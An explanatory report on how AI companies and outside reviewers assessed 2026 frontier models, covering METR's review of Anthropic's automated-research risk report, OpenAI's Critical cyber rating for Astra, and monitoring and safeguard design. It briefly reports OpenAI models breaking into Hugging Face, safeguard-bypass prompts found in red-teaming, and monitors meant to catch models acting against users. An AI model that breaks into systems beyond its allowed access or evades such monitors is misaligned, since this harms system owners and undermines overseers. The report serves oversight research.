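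If 85% is the right mark, all three models scored well below it. But finding the cause of a problem is only one part of research, and a test built from solved problems leaves out the ones nobody could solve. Mythos 5 also scored lower than its predecessor, so differences of a few points may mean little.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. The company concluded it had not crossed the threshold, but its task tests were saturating, and it raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment.

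Anthropic regards a doubling of the pace as an early warning. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the scenario Anthropic fears most is an advance of between a thousandfold and ten-billion-fold within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold advance, that would be between just over three and about ten and a half years of progress in one year. A company that had only just doubled its pace would still be some way from this, but it might not have long to respond if faster research leads to better AI, which then speeds up research again.

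### What Anthropic showed METR

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document. It contained an internal review of the risk report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions, and details of how the company had followed up on the answers. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, where it also learned more about how staff used the model, how the model scored on the capability index, and what kinds of mistakes the model made.

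METR then assessed each main claim separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe this way was very low. But it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's inference that the lack of full automation was enough to establish low risk. METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for problems that would make it disagree with the conclusion. It found several significant problems and no critical ones.

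#### Problems with the staff survey

Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR considered this a significant problem and suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting people enter any percentage.

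METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, even with better options. Its own randomised trials of AI and developer productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated the most it could do. A larger survey would reduce chance variation but would not correct an error that most respondents shared.

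Five of the 16 people did not initially answer "unlikely". With so small a sample, the true share among similar staff could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 56%. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Following up on only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose one person in five would change their answer when asked again, whichever answer they gave first. If Anthropic had questioned all 16 people again, about six on average would have given worrying final answers, four from the original five and two from the other eleven. Questioning only the five again would leave four worrying answers on average. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard and considered the problem minor, but it saw only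 summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording could have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff could see from its title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher safety level. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also counted the wording and the small sample as minor problems.

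#### A dangerous speed-up without full automation

METR's other objections would apply even if the survey were perfect. One is that AI might greatly accelerate progress before it can fully automate AI research, which Anthropic had argued Opus 4.6 could not do. METR gives the example of a company where AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people decide only the overall direction. The company would still need its researchers, but it might move much faster than before.

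Suppose, for illustration, that execution takes 90% of the time in a research project and deciding what to do takes 10%, and that AI makes execution ten times as fast. The project would take 0.9/10 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the original time, so research would run about five times as fast with people still making every important decision. Waiting for experiments to finish on limited computing power could reduce this gain considerably. This is a reason to measure the pace of research directly, as Anthropic does with its trend line, rather than infer it from whether a model can replace people.

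Anthropic used AI research as an "early proxy" for other dangerous fields, such as weapons development, because it understood AI research best. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before those fields, but it also asked for an explicit argument, for example from trials or from experts who had tried to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the claim in depth because it lacked the expertise.

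Anthropic's August report partly addresses this objection. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic interviewed someone in robotics who thought AI had made research there about 10% faster, and found that physical bottlenecks still limited AI's effect on biotechnology. It also looked at energy, semiconductors, weapons and other fields, where it was mostly too early to see much effect. One person's estimate for a whole field is weak evidence, but it is at least some test of the assumption.

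### Why METR agreed with the rating

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. The confidential material helped but was not enough by itself. METR was persuaded by evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field that mattered for the risk.

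The second piece of evidence is strongest for fields in which many researchers publish their work. A company that used the model to speed up its own AI research would have commercial reasons not to disclose it, so METR's tests and Anthropic's internal data are more useful in that case than a lack of public reports.

Anthropic released the model before METR's review and those months of public use, so they could not have justified the decision at the time, though they could confirm it afterwards. The review also covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Mythos Preview was already out when METR sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April, and the absence of known problems with Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about a much stronger successor.

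METR suggested measures that would not depend on staff opinion and might give earlier warning, such as how quickly training methods become more efficient and how much a company spends on different research inputs. Outsiders can't collect most of this data, so Anthropic would have to publish it or show it to a reviewer.

#### The answer that Anthropic miscounted

Anthropic had written that "none of the participants" thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. While answering METR's questions, it disclosed that one of the five people it had contacted never said the model fell short of it. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It proposed saying instead that 15 people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one had not answered directly.

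METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the software improvements in the question were only "modest". It therefore wrote an updated review without these two complaints and published both versions. It advised readers to use the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The expected corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate, but they would not resolve METR's objections to relying on the survey.

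One missing answer in 16 did not change METR's overall conclusion, but it shows what access can add. A reader of the public report could have criticised the sample size or questioned whether a survey was enough to support "very low", but could not have known that the count was wrong.

### What confidential access can and cannot settle

Companies have some good reasons to keep evidence from the public. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic removed text that might help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR saw all of the removed text, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, both drew on unredacted drafts. Readers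 can learn from such a review whether the removed text undermines the conclusion, even if they never see it.

This arrangement works less well when a company leaves out evidence without marking the gap. The section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not assess whether the company was right to withhold this material. Readers can at least see that something is missing when a paragraph is blacked out, but the sentence containing the miscounted answer looked complete.

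A nondisclosure agreement also gave Anthropic a general right to veto the review's publication. Anthropic did not use this right and requested no redactions. It had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people might have noticed if it was never published. Even so, a reviewer that needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism. METR called the process a pilot and wants companies in future reviews to be able to remove only sensitive details.

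METR obtained better terms in a separate project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it tested the companies' internal models itself and could read the models' chains of thought. According to METR (2026), the companies decided which confidential evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report. METR also stated that none of the withheld information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

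A reviewer that runs its own tests doesn't have to trust the company's scores. But this project examined whether AI agents inside a company could act against it, so its findings may not apply to automated research. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers and managers about their use of AI, more than 20 times as many as Anthropic had surveyed. The larger sample would make a chance result much less likely, but METR's doubts about how well people judge AI's effect on their own work would apply to these respondents too.

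Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the authority to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request one for the August report, even though Anthropic was by then less sure of its verdict on automated research.

### Testing Fable 5 through its filters

Most independent testers get no confidential material and have to use a model as customers do. In June, Fable 5's filters screened prompts about AI model engineering, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This made it hard for outsiders to measure the model's abilities in several of the areas that threat ratings cover, including AI research.

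*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when a flagged prompt went to the weaker Opus 4.8, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. A tester who didn't check the log could therefore credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answer. Testers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal instead, and could choose whether to retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

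The choice had a large effect on some scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI reported 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. Without refusals, Fable 5 could have scored anywhere from 55.56% to above 93%, because it might have correctly answered some questions that Opus 4.8 got wrong.

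Together, the two figures describe what a customer receives, which is relevant to the danger that remains after safeguards. Neither measures Fable 5's capability, because the lower one counts refusals as if the model didn't know the answer and the higher one is the joint result of two models. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so the filters were working on ordinary test questions. That doesn't show how well they would work against someone trying to get round them, and Anthropic could change them at any time.

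Some testers didn't run their usual tests. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to share the questions in its reasoning test, which it keeps secret so that models can't learn them in training.

### Government tests of foreign models

Government institutes can sometimes avoid this problem. In a comparison published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against that of leading American models. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards turned off to find out the most those models could do.

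Moonshot planned to make Kimi K3 open-weight, which means publishing the model's files so that anyone can run or modify it. The institutes released their results four days before the planned date, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of tests. They described these results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
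|---|---|---|
| Full control of a program, using known flaws | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the leading American models. If the 41 tasks count as independent trials, its true success rate on similar tasks was probably below about 7%, at least with the institutes' methods. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own if directed to and given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

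An outside test can also correct a developer's account of its own model. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and found it weaker than DeepSeek's technical report suggested and about eight months behind the best American systems, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had an interest in making its model look strong, whereas a developer defending a low threat rating has an interest in making its model look weak, and its tests need outside checking at least as much.

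Governments often express their findings as comparisons. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that this open-weight Chinese model was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The comparison helps people who know how dangerous Opus 4.6 is, but it does not assign GLM-5.2 to a threat category. The two models could also pose different risks despite similar abilities, because Anthropic can monitor its model and block users, while nobody can impose filters on every copy of an open-weight model.

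Publishing a model's files gives outside testers better access than they have to most American systems. They can run the model as often as they like, modify it and try to remove its refusals. UK AISI planned to run its broader set of tests on Kimi K3 once the files were public. But the files don't show how much the model has sped up its developer's research. An institute could use the files to test whether a model can do a researcher's job, but it would need data from inside the company to find out whether the pace of progress had doubled.

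Tests done after publication also come too late to prevent it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai warned in August that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the model's files for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. A developer that finds a serious danger during such a delay can still keep the files private, but it can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

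## How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity

OpenAI held back Astra because early tests suggested that the model might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. The company spent almost four weeks gathering evidence and tightening its controls before releasing the model on 3 September 2026. It announced its doubts before deciding on a rating, so outsiders can see which precautions came from the uncertainty and which came with the final rating.

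### What the threshold asks for

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

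Three of these words require a lot of judgement: "many", "hardened" and "novel". The framework sets no number for "many". A popular browser and a popular operating system are only two products, but they run on a huge number of computers. A "hardened" system has added defences that make it harder to attack, but protection comes in degrees, and a browser with one defence switched off is a much easier target than the version people install. An attack could be "novel" because the whole plan is new or only because it uses a new flaw. The framework's examples of novel operations include ones that rely on new zero-days, which suggests a new flaw is enough.

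No test score settles these questions. OpenAI published the scores that would count as a warning of Critical capability in biology, but it gave no such thresholds in its account of Astra's cybersecurity tests. The framework allows this because the final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

### The doubt of 7 August

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

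OpenAI's rules allowed it to act before reaching a verdict. Under its framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and the framework requires extra protection during development even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. The company therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the model's files, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also expanded its tests of the safeguards a release would need.

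### What the doubt changed inside the company

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives a fuller account of the pauses and controls. By then the company was also responding to a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Some of the measures that slowed Astra's development came from that incident and would have been necessary even if Astra had been weak at hacking.

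| What prompted the measures | Main measures |
|---|---|
| The Hugging Face incident, July | A pause on research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access; a two-week pause in some training; monitoring of all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The doubt about Astra, 7 August | The strictest isolation for work involving Astra; a pause on work that fell short of it; monitoring of all Astra's tool use, including everyday use by staff |
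| The Critical rating, 1 September | A formal requirement for sufficient safeguards during development and before release; restricted access to the strongest cybersecurity abilities |

The first two rows are not entirely separate. In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But in September, OpenAI wrote that the two-week training pause had followed the Hugging Face incident. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

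On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still paused, waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August.

#### Monitoring and the half-hour rule

Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on staff use of its strongest models and on its largest training runs. The new system covers far more and works in stages. Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored.

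OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

This rule applies the reasoning behind a precautionary rating to a single alarm. Staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run, which removes one of the weaknesses in OpenAI's response before the Hugging Face attack, when responders let a suspicious test continue. The rule still depends on people following it, and a run could continue for about an hour after the first detection. An hour is short compared with the time Astra needed to find its way into a hardened system, but it would be plenty for a model that already had a working exploit.

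### The evidence that settled the rating

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is OpenAI's best-known result for the model, but it is one of the weakest pieces of evidence for a Critical rating. Astra may have memorized some of the benchmark's 41 flaws during training. Each flaw also counts as fully solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a model with only a 56% chance of success per attempt on every flaw would have an even chance of a perfect score. More fundamentally, the benchmark tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw in one component of a browser, while the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in complete, protected systems.

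OpenAI's replacement test avoids the memory problem by using 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra outperformed Sol while producing far less text. Astra also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an attack, which the test didn't require. Finding and exploiting unreported flaws is closer to what the threshold describes than any score on the 20 known flaws.

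In another internal test, OpenAI checked directly whether the models could find unknown flaws. It chose 22 pieces of software like those it uses in its own systems, and 21 of them had flaws that had not been publicly disclosed. Astra broke 10 of the 22 and Sol broke one. OpenAI points out that its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because other barriers surround it. The result shows that Astra can find new flaws in ordinary programs, but not that it can get through several layers of defence.

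#### The trials on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI had its own security experts supervise long trials of Astra against widely used, hardened software. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Astra was given a goal, the software's source code, standard research tools and web access, and it could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

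Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack got out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

The operating system took less time. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and used them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. An attacker would first need an account on that machine, so this is only one stage of a break-in. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of both products and has not named either.

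These trials are the strongest evidence for the rating because Astra found unknown flaws in hardened targets and built working exploits with almost no human help, which matches most of the threshold's wording. The experts intervened slightly by asking for a second attempt on the browser, but this made the task harder and gave Astra no technical guidance. It matters more that OpenAI gives results for only two targets and doesn't say how many attempts failed.

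### Irregular's less alarming result

Irregular, which also tests models for Anthropic, reached a more cautious conclusion. In its FrontierCyber test, a model tries to break into real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
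| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Astra found new flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used database system, and Irregular judged that attackers could use the model to cause "meaningful risk to real-world systems". But neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one browser challenge, for example, the testers had switched off the sandbox, so Astra's exploit would not have been enough to take over an ordinary installation.

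Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, the skill of avoiding a target's defences. Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and Sol in 51%. An attacker who breaks in but is quickly noticed may be stopped, so this result weakens the case that Astra could carry out a whole attack on a well-defended organisation. It is less relevant to the condition about zero-day exploits, which doesn't include evasion.

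The difficulty labels are the testers' predictions. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't always match how difficult a challenge is for a model. The Elite result is still worth taking seriously, but it covers only seven challenges.

### Why OpenAI still judged the threshold met

OpenAI reported Irregular's findings alongside its own and concluded that Astra met the threshold, without explaining in detail how it weighed them. Its reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct from the framework. A success proves that a model has an ability even if the model fails other tests, because a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. OpenAI gave Astra web access, many copies of itself and more than a day to work, as a state or a wealthy criminal group could also do.

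Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two sets of results. Suppose that OpenAI's two targets and Irregular's seven Elite challenges were equally hard, and that Astra had the same chance against each. Given that it broke two of the nine, the probability that both were OpenAI's is

2/9 × 1/8 = 1/36, or about 2.8%.

The targets or the test conditions therefore probably differed. If Astra succeeded in OpenAI's tests because it had web access and many copies of itself, Irregular's result is weak evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could do. If the Elite challenges were harder, there are protected systems that Astra can't yet break. Astra could still be rated Critical in that case, because the threshold only requires success against "many" hardened systems.

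The calculation is rough. If OpenAI left out trials that failed, the two sets of results are closer than they look, and the evidence for the rating is weaker.

A strict reader could still object that a browser and an operating system are a narrow basis for the threshold's phrases "all severity levels" and "critical systems". OpenAI also summarizes the rating more loosely than the threshold is worded, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". That leaves room for more human help than the threshold's "without human intervention". On this reading, the evidence shows that Astra is close to Critical and perhaps past it, and "meets" is slightly too strong.

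The objection would not have changed Astra's rating. OpenAI held on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and everything it learned afterwards made that harder to rule out. By September it had also paid for much of the extra security, so rating Astra too high would cost less. The exact wording will matter more for the next model. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how much weaker than Astra a model would have to be for OpenAI to rate it only High.

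### The limits on release

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version reviews code for security problems and fixes them, but it refuses more advanced work such as showing that a flaw can be exploited, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI kept those abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders.

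Access is also limited within the programme. In one of OpenAI's tests, vetted users of Daybreak Blue could get Astra to complete 76.9% of tasks that simulate an attack for defensive purposes, compared with 7.4% for ordinary users. But on a broader set of cybersecurity requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% for vetted users. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version that refuses most work that could be used for either defence or attack.

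OpenAI designed these limits around three disasters it wanted to prevent: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. It then searched for ways around the safeguards. The search, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time, found new prompts that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies also searched and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

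OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to public use, to catch Astra acting against users' instructions. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions while it works, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI concedes that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes", and the monitor can't automatically pause some requests from developers' own software. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

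On 22 September, OpenAI released two later, cheaper models from Astra's family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It had trained them on the same types of data as Astra and with similar methods, but it rated both High for cybersecurity rather than Critical. The lower rating allowed OpenAI to release them with the older safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models.

### Whether the precaution worked

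The early part of the process worked much as it was meant to under the framework. OpenAI acted the day after it began to doubt the lower rating, 25 days before it was willing to say that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept Astra for most of August in systems it already considered too weak.

Anthropic had made a similar commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it withdrew the commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. In August, it said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can slow down for a few weeks and still release its model, though it doesn't refute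 Anthropic's argument about competitors.

The framework's stricter promises are harder to assess. OpenAI had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had worked out which protections "would meet a Critical standard". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a 2025 commentary, interpreted the category as an instruction to stop training the model. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and stopped parts of it, but continued other parts under the new controls. It restarted its largest training run four days before announcing the Critical rating.

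Whether this kept the promise depends on what the standard for Critical models is, and OpenAI's published framework doesn't contain one. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it when Astra reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI published two goals for its safeguards. They must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra's strongest abilities, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI gave no threshold for meeting either goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on the 2025 version, had already complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for High models, and the lack of a threshold is more serious for Critical models.

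#### Two days between verdict and release

OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its approval of the safeguards together, two days before the release. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, stressed the contrast between the company's warning and its decision to release the model. A TechRadar opinion piece, *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*, suggested that people might decline to use such a model. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that "no one fully understands the consequences of this".

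Astra's release was never much in doubt. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said during the August pause that it would eventually release the model. A review is less reassuring if everyone involved expects it to end in approval, even if the release date is undecided.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the complaint about speed. Its work on the safeguards began on 7 August, not 1 September, so it spent more than two days making Astra safe. The company also argues that defenders need strong models to find flaws before attackers do. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that others would develop similar abilities and that the world had to prepare. Astra also behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra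 the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts part of this case and expresses less nervousness about Astra than about some uses of Sol.

But the speed left outsiders almost no time to check the decision. OpenAI published the detailed evidence in the system card on the day of release and has kept the full report on the safeguards internal. UK AISI, which studied how easily people could monitor Astra, had too little time for a deep analysis and couldn't finish testing the model as an agent, the setting in which an unauthorised cyberattack would be most likely. OpenAI at first gave access only to selected organisations, and planned to end that phase within days. It could have extended the phase to give the institute more time without keeping Astra from defenders.

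## How category definitions direct monitoring, escalation and law

OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra, even during development, once the company had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. Five months before Astra's release, Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic's safety policy required no response to that ability because, unlike OpenAI's framework, it has no category for cyberattacks.

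### A danger without a category

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it generally, largely because of its hacking ability. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic said the decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

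None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that cyber operations were never a formal category, although earlier versions listed them as a capability under "active assessment". Version 3.0 removed that reference without explanation on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview the same day.

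Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may consider cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy reserves that word for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and even a very expensive attack might not qualify. This scope is defensible, but it put one of the company's most important release decisions outside its main safety rules.

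Anthropic was cautious anyway, so the missing cybersecurity category did no obvious harm, but it left the decision to the company. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws is at least High, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic's policy didn't specify what evidence would justify holding back a model skilled at hacking, or what safeguards would be enough to release it. The company could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing any cybersecurity threshold. When it released Fable 5 with filters to the public two months later, outsiders had no written standard for judging whether the filters were good enough.

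### What each threshold sets off

A category's effect also depends on the duty attached to it. OpenAI's ratings can stop a release, while Anthropic's thresholds mostly call for particular protections or disclosure. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
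|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Keep its ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Extend those protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with much stronger security against theft |
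| Misaligned AI | Describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects and publish the findings for outside review | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor the developer's own chief executive could misuse the models |

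Anthropic does not promise to follow the right-hand column unilaterally. The gap between that column and its own commitments is widest for misaligned AI, where the company commits to describing the danger once the threshold is crossed, but not to proving that the danger is acceptably small.

The wording of the threshold for automated research can also decide whether an outsider examines the evidence and whether Anthropic has to slow down. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then obtain an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information. The company has also promised to delay development of such models if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or if every competitor at that level has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker.

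### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. The most important changes, with the company's reasons, were:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Safety levels now describe safeguards, not models | It could match protections to specific abilities instead of broad classes of model |
| October 2024 | The self-replication threshold became a checkpoint | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for ASL-3 protections |
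| October 2024 | An argued case replaced fixed tests | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests changed often |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The threats in question depended little on theft by staff |
| February 2026 | Arguments and risk reports replaced future safety levels | Lists of controls for future models were too rigid |
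| April and July 2026 | New wording for the automated research threshold | The old wording did not fully capture what the company meant |
| May 2026 | New wording for CB-2 | The threshold should follow the actual threat more closely |

Anthropic's self-replication threshold concerned models that could copy themselves, adapt and keep running without help. At first, a model that reached it automatically needed stronger protections. After October 2024, reaching it only meant that Anthropic would test the model further and prepare safeguards faster. The company said it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threat.

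Anthropic's first policy set fixed tests that specified, for instance, how much computing power to spend on elicitation and how large a safety buffer to leave. Its replacement dropped these tests and required the company to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, as its precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 later showed, but outsiders lost a fixed standard they could check.

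#### From safety levels to arguments

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its original plan was only partly working. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, and governments were moving slowly. Some of the protections it had planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

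Anthropic replaced the later levels with the two sets of plans in the table above and a duty to publish regular risk reports. It rejected the option of defining those levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, because that would have gone against the policy's purpose.

The same revision removed the entry-level threshold for AI research, which had required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the danger from any model above that threshold to an acceptable level. The misalignment threshold now serves much of the same purpose. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic describes the new threshold as similar in spirit to the old one and believes that several past models would meet it. More models therefore meet the new threshold, but it requires less of the company when they do.

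#### New definitions for weapons and research

Until May 2026, a model met CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a very literal reading of this definition already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. The company had always meant a much larger effect, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert.

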